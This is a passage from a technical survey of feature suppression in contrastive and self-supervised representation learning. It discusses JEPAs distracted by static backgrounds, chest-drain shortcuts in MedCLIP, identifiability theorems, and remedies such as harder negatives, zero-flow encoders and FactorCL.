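The proof compares the ideal with a representation fitted to a single caption. In training, however, the image encoder has no access to the caption its output must match, so the second view is effectively a caption drawn at random from A and B. As before, the minimal sufficient representation of the image is then the predicted distribution of captions, p(v2|v1). The probability that a caption mentions a red car depends on the car's colour, and the probability that it mentions a street depends on the location. A minimal sufficient representation for this mixture can therefore contain both details.

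The theorem also concerns details that appear in only some of the captions, whereas all five captions of an image contain the planted number. The experiments therefore provide evidence that the planted number displaces other information, but they do not test the theorem. Bleeker and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear how much caption-specific information contrastive training captures.

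### Backgrounds that stay still

Video naturally contains an easy shared factor because most of a scene stays the same from one frame to the next. This matters for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which encode a frame, use that encoding and a known action to predict the next frame's representation, and compare the prediction with the next frame's actual encoding.

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, tested these architectures (JEPAs) on a million short sequences of a dot moving around a square, with the dot's movements as the actions. They added a background of random pixels or a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either replaced it in every frame or kept it fixed throughout a sequence. They trained the JEPAs with the VICReg and SimCLR losses, then tried to read the dot's position from the representation with a linear layer.

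The JEPAs located the dot well when the background changed in every frame, but failed when the background stayed the same, even after the team tuned the training settings for each kind and level of noise. A network that reconstructed the frames could locate the dot in both cases, as long as the background was no more than 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

A short argument shows why a JEPA can ignore the dot. Suppose the background consists of independent, normally distributed noise, and the encoder simply copies some of its values. Each term of the VICReg loss is then as low as it can be:

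1. The background is the same in the next frame, so a predictor that returns its input makes no error.
2. The background differs between sequences, so every output varies enough to avoid the variance penalty.
3. The noise values are independent, so the covariance penalty is zero.

The SimCLR loss has the same weakness, because an encoder can align the views perfectly and spread its representations evenly using the background alone. Encoding the dot as well would not lower either loss further. The background can therefore displace the dot even when optimisation succeeds.

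Sobal and colleagues also tried images with three dots in separate colour channels. The network received the movements of one dot, another moved unpredictably, and the third stayed still during a sequence. The errors below are root-mean-square distances, where the square has sides of length one:

| Method | Controlled dot | Unpredictable dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
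| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Trained on the positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |

Both JEPAs located the stationary dot but did badly on the controlled one, although its movements were fully predictable from the actions. SimCLR's error of 0.193 is still lower than an untrained network's. It is close to 0.180, the error for the unpredictable dot when a network is trained on the positions, so the SimCLR network may encode roughly where the dots started without tracking their movements.

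The inverse-dynamics network was trained to predict the action from the representations of two consecutive frames. Those representations encoded the controlled dot but not the stationary one, which doesn't help identify the action. Representations trained by reconstruction encoded both.

### The same failure in robot video

These experiments used toy images, and Sobal and colleagues only speculated that a network trained on dashboard-camera video might track clouds instead of traffic. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable failure in DROID, a collection of videos of people operating robot arms by remote control. The room, the lighting and the objects change between episodes but mostly stay the same within one.

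Zhang and colleagues used the trained networks to plan arm movements and scored each plan by how closely it followed the path a human operator had chosen. A plan identical to the operator's path scores 100%, and one no better than leaving the arm still scores zero. The network trained only on prediction scored zero. According to their analysis, it had encoded the scene and discarded information about the arm. Differences between episodes made up 75% of the variance in the representations on DROID. They made up 28% in a simulated task with an almost constant scene, where the same type of network could plan.

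Adding an inverse-dynamics loss made the network a strong planner on DROID. The three-dot experiment suggests a possible drawback, because a network trained with a loss that rewards information about actions can fail to encode things the robot does not control. The drawback may be smaller for Zhang and colleagues' network, because they combined the inverse-dynamics loss with prediction and a term that keeps the representations spread out. Sobal and colleagues' inverse-dynamics network had no such term.

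A planner can also become less reliable when its encoder keeps the background. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, report this problem in predictive models, including one based on DINO features, when the background changes or distracting objects appear at test time. They added an encoder that gives similar representations to states from which the same actions have similar consequences. This made planning more robust in a maze task and an object-pushing task, with representations up to ten times smaller. The original models could plan under normal conditions, so they must have retained the useful factors, and their weakness came from keeping the background as well.

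### What an audio collection teaches

In captioned audio, the competing factors come from the ordinary content of the captions. In *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, Tonmoy (2026) studied a model that represents sounds and text in the same space. After Tonmoy added a large amount of recorded speech to the training data, the model's accuracy at identifying spoken keywords rose from 13.3% to 89.4%, but its accuracy at recognising a speaker's emotion fell from 34.8% to 21.1%.

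That fall is not clearly displacement. The new recordings came with their transcripts, and a transcript does not normally record the tone of voice, so the views did not share emotion. Tonmoy's next experiments are more informative, because they used captions that name the emotion. Both runs started from the model with the added speech, used the same settings and went through their data about 2.6 times:

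| Further training data | Clips | Emotion accuracy | Keyword accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.1% | 89.4% |
| Actors speaking twelve fixed sentences in six emotions | 7,442 | 50.8% | 84.5% |
| Varied recordings with captions that mention emotion or vocal sounds | 29,428 | 21.0% | 92.9% |

The larger collection had no effect on emotion recognition, even though its audio and captions shared information about emotion. A typical caption describes a man yelling with ducks in the background. The ducks alone distinguish this clip from nearly all the others, so the network can find the right caption without detecting the yelling. In the actors' recordings, many clips contain the same sentence, so the network has to use the emotion to tell them apart.

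Tonmoy then tested this explanation on the larger collection without changing the audio. Putting clips with similar scenes in the same batch did not improve emotion accuracy, which was 22.2%, compared with 23.1% for random batches. The captions within each batch were more similar, but they still differed in enough details to identify most clips.

When 16 short captions describing only the emotional tone replaced the 25,392 different captions, emotion accuracy rose from 22.1% to 31.0% and keyword accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.3%, averaged over three runs. Tonmoy concludes that a contrastive network learns an attribute only when it cannot separate the negatives without that attribute.

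The new captions also changed what the views shared. Sixteen captions can carry at most 4 bits, and those bits were now about emotion, so the views no longer shared the scene. The experiment therefore resembles the Colorful Moving-MNIST comparison between videos that share both background and digit and videos that share only the digit. It is good evidence that the scene descriptions had displaced emotion, but it does not separate the effect of the negatives from that of removing the scene from the captions.

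The size of the effect is less certain. Each result in the table comes from a single run, and the main emotion test, like the 7,442 clips, uses actors speaking fixed sentences. On a collection with improvised speech, the new captions raised accuracy only from 20.4% to 22.3%, although the improvement appeared in all three runs.

### Drains in chest X-rays

Medical images contain a well-known natural shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a chest drain, and the drain is often easier to see on an X-ray than the condition itself. A classifier can therefore do well by detecting drains, but it will then miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

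In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for this shortcut in MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text. They froze its image encoder and trained linear classifiers on the outputs of successive blocks. The final classifier scored 0.840 for X-rays with drains and 0.812 for those without, on the ranking measure used in the glaucoma study.

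The gap is small compared with an earlier result that Pedersen and colleagues cite for the same collection of X-rays, in which a network trained on labels scored 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. They also cite a study that tested six CLIP-based models, including MedCLIP, without training a classifier. These models also did better on X-rays with drains.

MedCLIP scored 0.812 on the group without drains, which suggests that drains had not displaced the signs of the disease. None of those X-rays should contain a drain, so a classifier that recognised only drains would score about 0.5. The encoder may well keep information about drains, but it also keeps something else that helps identify a collapsed lung.

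Errors in the drain labels make this result less reliable. Another network assigned these labels for X-rays without pneumothorax, and of five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected, three were labelled as having no drain but did have one. MedCLIP's training also differs from plain InfoNCE because it uses medical concepts to set how similar each image and text should be. A direct test for displacement would compare MedCLIP with the same model trained on X-rays without drains.

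## Whether the best solution keeps every shared factor, from 2021

In the photograph example, suppose the background has 10 bits instead of 3, so that the crops share 12 bits in total. With K = 16 candidates, the InfoNCE bound still cannot exceed 4 bits. It depends as follows on what the encoder records:

| The encoder records | Bound, 3-bit background (bits) | Bound, 10-bit background (bits) |
|---|---|---|
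| Class only | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Background only | 2.63 | 3.985 |
| Class and background | 3.57 | 3.996 |

The 10-bit background alone almost always identifies the partner, as the random numbers that Chen, Luo and Li added to images do. Adding the class then lowers the loss by only 0.011 bits, compared with 0.94 bits with a 3-bit background.

The order of learning also matters. An encoder that learns the class first can still lower its loss by 2.14 bits by adding the background, but adding the class lowers the loss by almost nothing if the encoder has already learned the background.

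The loss is still lowest when the encoder records both, so the best solution in this example keeps every shared factor, even if training is unlikely to find it. Two lines of research since 2021 have examined whether this is true in general, and they appear to reach opposite conclusions.

### The lowest loss with a factor missing

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss and still ignore a factor that both views share. In their model, several independent features, such as colour and shape, determine an image, and the distortions that produce the views never change these features. The encoder maps each image to a point on a sphere.

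An encoder suppresses a set of features if its outputs have the same distribution whatever values those features take, which means the outputs carry zero bits of information about those features. An encoder distinguishes the features if different values always lead to different outputs.

Their first proposition assumes that each feature is a point on a sphere of the same dimension as the output, with every position equally likely. An encoder that outputs only the colour achieves perfect alignment, because both views have the same colour, and perfect spread, because the colours cover the sphere evenly. With unlimited negatives, the loss depends only on alignment and spread, so no encoder can do better. An encoder that outputs only the shape does equally well. Therefore, for any feature, some optimal encoders suppress it and others distinguish it.

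An optimal encoder may not represent even one of the shared features. Let colour and shape be independent, uniformly distributed angles, and let the encoder output their sum. The sum is the same in both views and uniform on the circle, so the loss is again minimal. But the sum is independent of each angle taken alone, just as the XOR of two independent fair bits is independent of each bit.

The 10-bit background has only 1,024 values, so it does not produce such a tie. These values cannot cover a sphere evenly, and two images sometimes share the same value. A continuous factor has neither limitation.

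Robinson and colleagues also tested whether encoders with a lower loss can have worse representations. They trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a set of synthetic images with ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Encoders with a lower loss tended to have a lower readout error for colour but a higher one for shape and texture. They also studied seven encoders trained on STL-digits, which has copies of a handwritten digit pasted over each STL-10 photograph. Similarly, encoders with a lower loss tended to be better at recognising the digits but worse at recognising the objects.

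These are correlations across only seven encoders, and a training setting could affect the loss and the representation separately. Still, the Trifeature encoder with the lowest loss would probably be relatively poor at representing shape.

As with the large and small digits, the number of bits does not explain why colour dominates on Trifeature, because ten colours carry no more information than ten shapes or ten textures. Ease of learning is again a likelier reason, since a linear readout of an untrained network already classifies colour well.

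### Theorems that recover the shared factors

In the same year, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved that the best encoder keeps all the factors that never change between views. They call these factors the content, c, and the factors that can change the style, s. The main theorem makes four assumptions:

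1. A smooth, invertible function with a smooth inverse generates each image from its content and style, so the image determines both.
2. All factors are continuous, with a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere.
3. The content is identical in both views. Every style factor has some chance of changing, and when it does, it can move to any nearby value.
4. The encoder is smooth and has exactly as many outputs as there are content factors, each between 0 and 1.

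The loss is the limit that InfoNCE approaches with unlimited negatives when the critic uses squared distance:

E‖z1 − z2‖² − H(z1)

Every encoder that minimises this loss outputs an invertible function of c. Its output therefore determines the content completely and depends on nothing else. The proof has three steps:

1. Some function of the content alone is uniform over the range of outputs. It gives perfect alignment and the highest possible entropy, so every other minimiser must achieve both too.
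2. Perfect alignment rules out any dependence on style, because a small change in style would otherwise make the two outputs differ.
3. The encoder therefore maps the content smoothly to a uniform distribution with the same number of dimensions, which is possible only if the map is invertible.

Content includes irrelevant factors, such as a background that never changes between views. Style can also contain shared information. If a style factor changes only slightly between views, one view gives a lot of information about the factor's value in the other, but the optimal encoder still drops it. Content is therefore a continuous counterpart of Gács and Körner's common information.

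When content influences style, which the theorem allows, an encoder that records only content also reveals something about style. In simulations with five factors of each kind, von Kügelgen and colleagues predicted the true factors from the representation. The share of variance explained, R², was at least 0.98 for content. For style, it was at most 0.07 when the factors were independent and 0.80 when style depended on content. An encoder with fewer outputs than content factors learned a mixture of those factors, while one with more used the extra outputs for style, which raises the entropy.

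The theory worked less well on rendered images of seven kinds of object, where the object should have counted as content in every test. A linear readout identified the object perfectly when the team created the second view by changing selected factors directly and rendering the scene again. With ordinary image distortions, it was correct 97% of the time when colour distortion and large crops were combined, but only 42% with colour distortion alone and 28% with large crops alone. Guessing would give 14%. With large crops alone, the representation predicted the background colour almost perfectly, which suggests that colour had displaced the object.

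Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that image distortions can introduce variation outside their model and change several factors together. The theorem also does not cover discrete factors, such as the kind of object.

*Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to views of different types, such as images and captions. Each type has its own generating function and encoder, and some factors that affect only that type and must be independent of all the others. The conclusion about content is the same. In simulations, the representation predicted content with an R² of at least 0.95 and the factors specific to one view with an R² of zero.

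Daunhawer and colleagues also trained on rendered scenes with captions. Each image and its caption always shared the object's shape and position, while the colour name in the caption depended partly on a randomly chosen palette. The encoders captured shape and position well once they had more than three or four outputs. Larger encoders also captured some of the colour, without losing shape or position. No shared factor suppressed another in this experiment, so sharing several factors does not by itself cause suppression.

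Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, allow any number of views, each showing only some of the factors. One of their examples has six factors, here called A to F, and four views:

| View | Factors it shows |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 2 | A, B, C, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, F |
| 4 | A, B, D, E, F |

All four views contain A and B. Under smoothness and density assumptions like the earlier ones, encoders that each have two outputs recover exactly A and B, up to an invertible function. The loss adds the distances between the outputs for every pair of views and subtracts the entropy of each output.

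Views 1 and 2 share one group of factors (A, B, C and E), and views 1 and 3 share another (A, B, C and D). Yao and colleagues prove that if both groups are recoverable, so is their overlap (A, B and C). Factor E is recoverable on its own if it is independent of that overlap.

Training separate encoders for every combination of views would be impractical, so another theorem uses one encoder per view and learned switches that select which outputs to compare. This approach requires knowing the number of factors behind each view, but not the size of each shared group. In simulations with independent factors, R² was close to 1 for the shared factors and close to 0 for the rest. Yao and colleagues name discrete factors and limited samples as the main gaps between theory and practice.

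All these theorems recover a group of factors, but don't necessarily separate the factors within it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, call such block-level guarantees weaker than recovering each factor individually, but often more realistic. Like mutual information, these guarantees don't ensure that a later linear classifier can read out the factors, because the invertible function may be too complicated.

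### How both results can be right

The theorems describe different encoders:

| | Robinson and colleagues' first proposition | Recovery theorems with a fixed output size |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the representation | Room for one feature | Exactly enough room for all the content |
| Distribution of the factors | Independent, each uniform on a sphere | Any smooth, positive density, with dependence allowed |
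| Encoder | May be discontinuous | Smooth |
| Training | Unlimited negatives, exact minimum | Unlimited negatives, exact minimum |

Most of the disagreement comes from the size of the representation. If colour and shape are each a point on an ordinary sphere, each has two dimensions, so together they need four. Robinson and colleagues' encoder outputs a point on a single two-dimensional sphere, which either feature alone can fill. The recovery theorems would require a four-dimensional output, and a single two-dimensional feature cannot spread smoothly over that space.

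Without smoothness, even a large representation would not guarantee that the best solution keeps every shared factor. If one feature is a number distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the encoder could send its digits alternately to two outputs, so that 0.271828 becomes 0.212 and 0.788. The outputs would then cover the unit square evenly, and using the second output for another feature would not improve the objective. A smooth encoder cannot do this exactly, because it can only map a line to a curve, which has no area. However, it could wind the curve through the square so tightly that a limited number of negatives would not reveal the gaps.

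The distribution of the factors matters because the labels in later tasks are usually discrete. Suppose the background B is uniform between 0 and 1, the class C is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the encoder has one output. The encoder could output B or (C + B)/4. Both are identical across views and uniform between 0 and 1, so they have the same loss. But B leaves out the class, while (C + B)/4 determines both factors. The recovery theorems do not cover this case, although photographs often combine a discrete class with a nearly continuous background.

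Both sides also assume unlimited negatives and perfect optimisation. In the example with the 10-bit background, the exact minimum requires the class, but learning it gains only the last 0.011 bits. A recovery theorem can therefore be correct about the minimum while real training stops close to that minimum with a factor missing.

### Harder negatives and lower temperatures

If a factor suppresses others because it makes matching easy, one remedy is to use negatives with the same value of that factor as the positive. If all 16 candidates in the example with the 10-bit background have the same background, the class lowers the loss by 1.85 bits instead of 0.011.

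Robinson and colleagues' second proposition, under the same assumptions as their first, shows that if all the candidates for a view in each batch have the same colour, every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses colour. For each colour, the encoder's outputs have to cover the entire sphere evenly, so they have the same distribution for every colour and contain no information about colour.

Real batches are less extreme. Engineers can select harder negatives, which the encoder currently finds similar to the view, or lower the temperature, which gives such negatives more weight. On Trifeature, encoders trained with easy negatives and high temperatures represented colour well but shape and texture poorly. Harder negatives and lower temperatures reversed this pattern. Both adjustments influenced which features the encoder learned, but neither improved all three.

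Tonmoy describes a 2024 method that draws a view's negatives from the cluster of similar examples the view belongs to. The second proposition implies that using only such negatives could remove from the representation whatever the cluster's members have in common, which a later task may need.

### Implicit feature modification

Robinson and colleagues designed implicit feature modification to avoid this trade-off. It alters the images' representations rather than the images themselves. For each view, it moves the true partner's vector a distance ε away from the view's vector and moves every negative the same distance towards it. These changes raise the loss more than any others of the same size. With a dot product as the critic, they lower the true partner's score by ε/τ and raise each negative's score by the same amount. The training loss is the average of the ordinary loss and this modified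 one, so training still rewards the encoder for keeping the features it already uses.

The modified loss equals an ordinary loss in which each negative counts exp(2ε/τ) times, or about 55 times when ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.05. In the example with the 10-bit background, if the critic completely rules out candidates with the wrong background, one accidental match adds 5.8 bits to the loss instead of 1, and recording the class lowers the loss by 0.063 bits instead of 0.011. The incentive to record the class is almost six times as large but still small, which may help explain why the method did not work for VSE++ in the experiments with planted numbers.

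It worked better on Trifeature, where it improved the readout of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. The gains on ordinary images were modest. On ImageNet-100, it raised the accuracy of MoCo-v2, a contrastive method that stores past examples as negatives, from 80.4% to between 80.7% and 81.1%.

On lung scans, setting ε = 0.1 raised the variance explained in a measure of breathing capacity from 0.566 to 0.615, while accuracy on a breathlessness scale stayed at 50.4%. The method adds no noticeable computation, and every value of ε up to 0.2 improved results on the image benchmarks.

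### A loss that requires sufficiency

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Encoders*, replace the matching task altogether. They train the representation of one view directly to be sufficient for the other:

I(v1;v2|z2) = 0

This holds when v1 has the same distribution given z2 as it has given v2. Wang and colleagues compare the two distributions using rectified flow, a technique from image generation for learning to move samples from one distribution to another. If X is drawn from the first distribution and X′ independently from the second, the flow's velocity at a given midpoint is the average of X′ − X over all pairs with that midpoint. If the distributions are identical, swapping X and X′ makes no difference, so the average is zero at every midpoint. They also prove the converse. Their loss trains a network to estimate the velocity and the encoder to bring it to zero.

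Encoding only a shortcut feature does not minimize this loss. If both views contain the same watermark, a z2 that encodes only the watermark can predict that part of v1. But if v2 contains any other information about v1, the distributions of v1 given z2 and given v2 differ, and the velocity is not zero everywhere.

To test this, the team covered a ninth of each image with a random patch that was specific to that image. They trained a zero-flow encoder, SimCLR with the same small encoder architecture, and the masked autoencoder MAE, then measured linear readout accuracy:

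| Data | Method | Clean images | Images with patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | Zero-flow | 49.8% | 52.2% |
| STL-10 | SimCLR | 70.2% | 10.0% |
| STL-10 | MAE | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| ImageNet | Zero-flow | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| ImageNet | SimCLR | 15.3% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | MAE | 8.3% | 8.1% |

SimCLR's performance fell to chance on both datasets, while the zero-flow encoder's did not drop. Images reconstructed from the zero-flow encoder's representation showed both the patch and the original content, as sufficiency requires. The method therefore keeps the patch in the representation but prevents it from displacing the rest of the image.

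The protection comes with much lower accuracy on clean images, where SimCLR was 20 points more accurate on STL-10 and more than twice as accurate on ImageNet. MAE was just as robust as the zero-flow encoder and slightly more accurate, though it used a different architecture. Zero-flow training also needs a second network for the velocity and does not directly apply to discrete data such as text.

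### Rewarding several directions at once

*Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition of suppression, under which an encoder suppresses a feature if a linear readout cannot recover it exactly. Suppose an encoder stores only a background bit and the XOR of that bit with a class bit. It suppresses the class bit by this definition, but not by Robinson and colleagues' definition, because the two stored bits together determine the class bit.

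Fisher contrastive learning treats each image as a class whose members are its two views. It calculates how much the outputs vary within pairs, ΣW, and between the averages of different pairs, ΣB, and maximises

tr[ (ΣW + λI)⁻¹ ΣB ]

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. For uncorrelated outputs and a very small λ, this is the sum of each output's variation between images divided by its variation within pairs. A copy of an existing output adds almost nothing, so the encoder has a reason to find new directions.

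Wu and colleagues prove a recovery theorem for this score. It concerns the d functions of the input that stay most stable between views, where d is the number of outputs. The outputs must be uncorrelated with variance one, and there must be a gap, γ, between the stability of these functions and that of all others. The total squared error of a linear readout for the d functions is then at most

(a + η) / (mγ)

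Here a is the score shortfall caused by the network's limits, η is the shortfall caused by imperfect training, and m is a constant that depends on λ. An encoder with neither shortfall recovers all of these functions exactly.

The gap condition is hard to meet when factors never change between views, because every function of such a factor is perfectly stable. In the enlarged photograph example, the 12 shared bits have 4,096 combinations, which give 4,095 independent functions besides the constant. If the encoder can compute any function of its input, there is a gap only when it has exactly 4,095 outputs. With 1,023 or fewer, functions of the background alone can reach the maximum score, so the best solution may again leave out the class.

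In a simulation, Wu and colleagues placed two C-shaped classes in the first two of 18 coordinates and filled the other 16 with noise that both views largely shared. A nearest-neighbour classifier was correct 85.3% of the time with Fisher contrastive learning and 58.0% with SimCLR (guessing gives 50%). They reported a single run. The two informative coordinates had more than ten times the variance of any noise coordinate, which suits a score that rewards variation between images. The test would be harder with a weak useful factor and a strong irrelevant one.

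The medical application was diagnosing a rare leukaemia from images of blood cells. The team trained encoders on a public collection of cell images, fine-tuned them on 82 patients and tested them on 24 others. Fisher contrastive learning classified 18 patients correctly, VICReg 17 and SimCLR 16. Differences of one or two patients are too small to establish which method is better, and the experiment did not measure whether any particular feature had been suppressed.

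With batch size N and d outputs, SimCLR compares all pairs of views, which takes time proportional to N²d, while the standard calculation for Fisher contrastive learning takes time proportional to Nd² + d³. The Fisher loss is therefore faster to compute for large batches with few outputs, but the time rises steeply if engineers add outputs to make room for more factors.

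## Useful information that only one view contains, from 2022

An encoder that keeps every shared factor can still lack information the task needs. In the photograph example, the tag U appears only in the first crop, so recording it does not help match the crops. *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* gives a real case in which the two views are a video and its soundtrack. They may share enough information to identify a person but not enough to follow a moving object.

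Multi-view redundancy is the assumption that v1 contains little information about the target T that v2 lacks, so I(v1;T|v2) is small. The 2022 paper drops this assumption and calculates what a minimal sufficient representation loses when I(v1;T|v2) is not small.

### The size of the loss

Its first theorem gives the target information in the minimal sufficient representation, zmin:

I(zmin;T) = I(v1;T) − I(v1;T|v2)

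In the photograph example, this is 3 − 1 = 2 bits, the class without the tag. Any other sufficient representation z contains an additional I(z;T|v2) bits of information about T, so (C,B,U) recovers the missing bit. If the target is a number and prediction errors follow a bell curve of fixed width, each missing bit quadruples the lowest achievable mean squared error.

The earlier retention bound limits the loss to at most I(v1;T|v2), whereas the theorem says that the loss equals this amount. The equality requires that zmin contain nothing about v1 that v2 does not reveal:

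I(zmin;v1|v2) = 0

The paper treats this condition as part of minimality, but the condition fails in the noisy-bit example because zmin is the whole bit. If the task is to predict that bit, zmin loses no information, although the theorem gives a loss of 0.47 bits.

A second condition, I(v1;v2|zmin,T) = 0, is necessary. The proof derives it from sufficiency, but sufficiency guarantees only I(v1;v2|zmin) = 0. The XOR example meets the first condition but not the second, so the formula gives I(zmin;T) = 0 − 1 = −1 bit, which is impossible.

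A weaker claim holds without either condition. The minimal sufficient representation never contains more information about T than any other sufficient representation does. This follows from the data processing inequality, because the minimal sufficient representation is a function of every other sufficient one.

### Keeping more of the input

Since the target is unknown during training, the paper proposes to keep more information of every kind. It maximises

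I(z1;z2) + λ1 I(z1;v1) + λ2 I(z2;v2)

where λ1 and λ2 set the weight of the added terms. The team tested two ways to raise I(z;v):

1. A decoder reconstructs the view from its representation, and the loss includes the squared error. A smaller error means that z leaves less uncertainty about v.
2. A second InfoNCE term matches each view with a noisy copy of its own representation. Because the noise has a fixed size, I(z;v) can rise only if the representations spread out, so this term gives extra weight to spread.

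They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and used linear readouts on six other image collections, covering textures, digits, clothing, birds, flowers and traffic signs. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | No added term | With reconstruction | With second InfoNCE term |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 59.8% | 63.8% | 63.6% |
| BYOL | 59.9% | 62.5% | 63.3% |
| Barlow Twins | 57.0% | 58.3% | 59.3% |

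Accuracy on CIFAR-10 itself changed by less than half a point in every case, but some gains on other datasets were large. Adding reconstruction raised SimCLR's accuracy on flowers from 42.8% to 54.2%, and an encoder trained on STL-10 improved from 80.3% to 94.7% on traffic signs. Gains were smaller after training on ImageNet, where accuracy rose from 61.0% to 61.6% on ImageNet itself and by at most 3.7 points on other datasets.

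Reconstruction could have restored a shared factor that the network had suppressed, so these gains do not prove that the recovered information was unshared. Longer training provides better evidence. Between 100 and 600 epochs, plain SimCLR became more accurate on CIFAR-10 but less accurate on the other datasets, as one would expect if the encoder gradually discarded information its views did not share.

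The team also added the penalties that Federici et al. and Tsai et al. use to remove unshared information. Accuracy hardly changed, so the team concluded that SimCLR's representation was already close to minimal. However, they chose the strength of each penalty by its accuracy on CIFAR-10, which would select a weak penalty if a strong one lowered accuracy. A weak penalty would have little effect on any representation, minimal or not.

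The problem also arises without paired views. The second InfoNCE term raised the accuracy on flowers of a network trained on CIFAR-10 labels from 46.1% to 53.2%. That network's training objective, too, did little to preserve details that were not needed to predict the labels.

Like Linsker's infomax principle, the added terms reward noise as much as useful details. If an encoder already outputs (C,B), adding the tag raises I(z1;v1) by one bit, and so does adding any one of the four noise bits. Adding all five bits ensures that the tag is kept, but a classifier may then need more labelled examples to learn which bits to ignore. In the experiments, accuracy rose and then fell as the weight λ increased from 0.001 to 10, and the paper gives noise as the likely reason for the fall.

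### Separating shared from unique information

Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Factorized Contrastive Learning*, tried to keep the useful unshared information without the noise. Their method, FactorCL, divides the information that both views together carry about the target into three parts:

| Part | Formula | Photograph example (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | I(v1;v2) − I(v1;v2\|T) | 5 − 3 = 2 |
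| Unique to v1 | I(v1;T) − I(v1;v2) + I(v1;v2\|T) | 3 − 5 + 3 = 1 |
| Unique to v2 | I(v2;T) − I(v1;v2) + I(v1;v2\|T) | 2 − 5 + 3 = 0 |

The second formula equals I(v1;T|v2), and the third equals I(v2;T|v1). Each view has two encoders, one for the shared information and one for the information unique to that view, and a classifier then uses all four representations.

Training maximises each formula, so it needs a lower bound for the terms with a plus sign and an upper bound for those with a minus sign. InfoNCE provides the lower bound. For the upper bound, Liang and colleagues reuse the critic f that InfoNCE has trained:

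E[f(v1,v2)] − E′[f(v1,v2)]

An ideal critic's average score is the mutual information I(v1;v2) over positive pairs and minus a Kullback–Leibler divergence over random pairs, apart from a function of v1 that cancels when the second average is subtracted from the first. The divergence is never negative, so the difference is at least I(v1;v2).

The upper bound can be very loose. For the noisy bit, it is 1.27 bits when the true value is 0.53. For the photograph example, it is infinite, because an ideal critic gives a score of minus infinity to two crops with different backgrounds. A real critic gives finite scores, but then the result may not be an upper bound. On Gaussian data, the bound was tighter and more stable than the earlier bound it builds on.

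The formulas also contain T, which is unavailable without labels. FactorCL replaces T with distorted copies of the views, assuming that a view and its copy share exactly the information relevant to the task. For the first crop, a suitable distortion would keep the class and the tag and randomise the background and the noise.

The distortion applied to the second view must take the first view into account. In one example, a caption compares a car's speed to a cheetah's, and the image shows the car on a highway. The method only flips the image, because cropping might remove the highway, which suggests speed. Dufumier, Castillo Navarro and colleagues (*What to align in multimodal contrastive learning?*, 2024) call this requirement unrealistic, because choosing such distortions requires knowing which information matters to the task. For instance, if a caption mentions a yellow flower, the image's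 colours must not be changed.

Liang and colleagues tested the split on synthetic data, in which one group of hidden variables affects both views and another affects only the first. They estimated how many bits each representation of the first view carried about each group:

| Representation of v1 | Bits about v1's own variables | Bits about the shared variables |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-view matching | 4.45 | 12.61 |
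| Matching with labels | 5.17 | 7.48 |
| FactorCL, unique part | 7.83 | 9.47 |
| FactorCL, shared part | 6.25 | 10.13 |

FactorCL kept more unique information than the other methods, but it did not cleanly separate that information from shared information. Its "unique" representation contained more bits about the shared variables than about the unique ones.

They then tested FactorCL on five collections of real data, using distortions in one version and labels in another:

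| Task | Plain matching | FactorCL with distortions | FactorCL with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease and mortality, hospital records (MIMIC) | 66.7% | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| Sentiment and emotion, monologue videos (MOSEI) | 71.0% | 74.9% | 77.3% |
| Sentiment, YouTube videos (MOSI) | 46.2% | 52.9% | 70.7% |
| Humour, recorded talks (UR-FUNNY) | 50.1% | 60.5% | 63.5% |
| Sarcasm, television shows (MUStARD) | 53.5% | 55.8% | 69.9% |

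On average, FactorCL with distortions was 4.8 points more accurate than plain matching, and using labels instead of distortions added another 9.4 points, so the distortions were a poor substitute for labels. The design of the distortions mattered in a test with images and figurative captions, where caption-aware distortions gave 95.2% accuracy and ordinary ones 92.8%. But a simpler method, which adds contrastive learning within each view to matching across views, also reached 95.2%.

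### Information that appears only in combination

Some target information is in neither view alone, as in the XOR example. For that example, FactorCL's formulas give −1 bit of shared information and 1 bit unique to each view. The total of 1 bit is correct, but the split is wrong because neither view has 1 bit on its own.

Partial information decomposition, which *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* introduced in 2010, gives this case a separate term, called synergy. With R for redundant information, Q1 and Q2 for what is unique to each view, and S for synergy:

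I(v1,v2;T) = R + Q1 + Q2 + S

I(v1;T) = R + Q1

I(v2;T) = R + Q2

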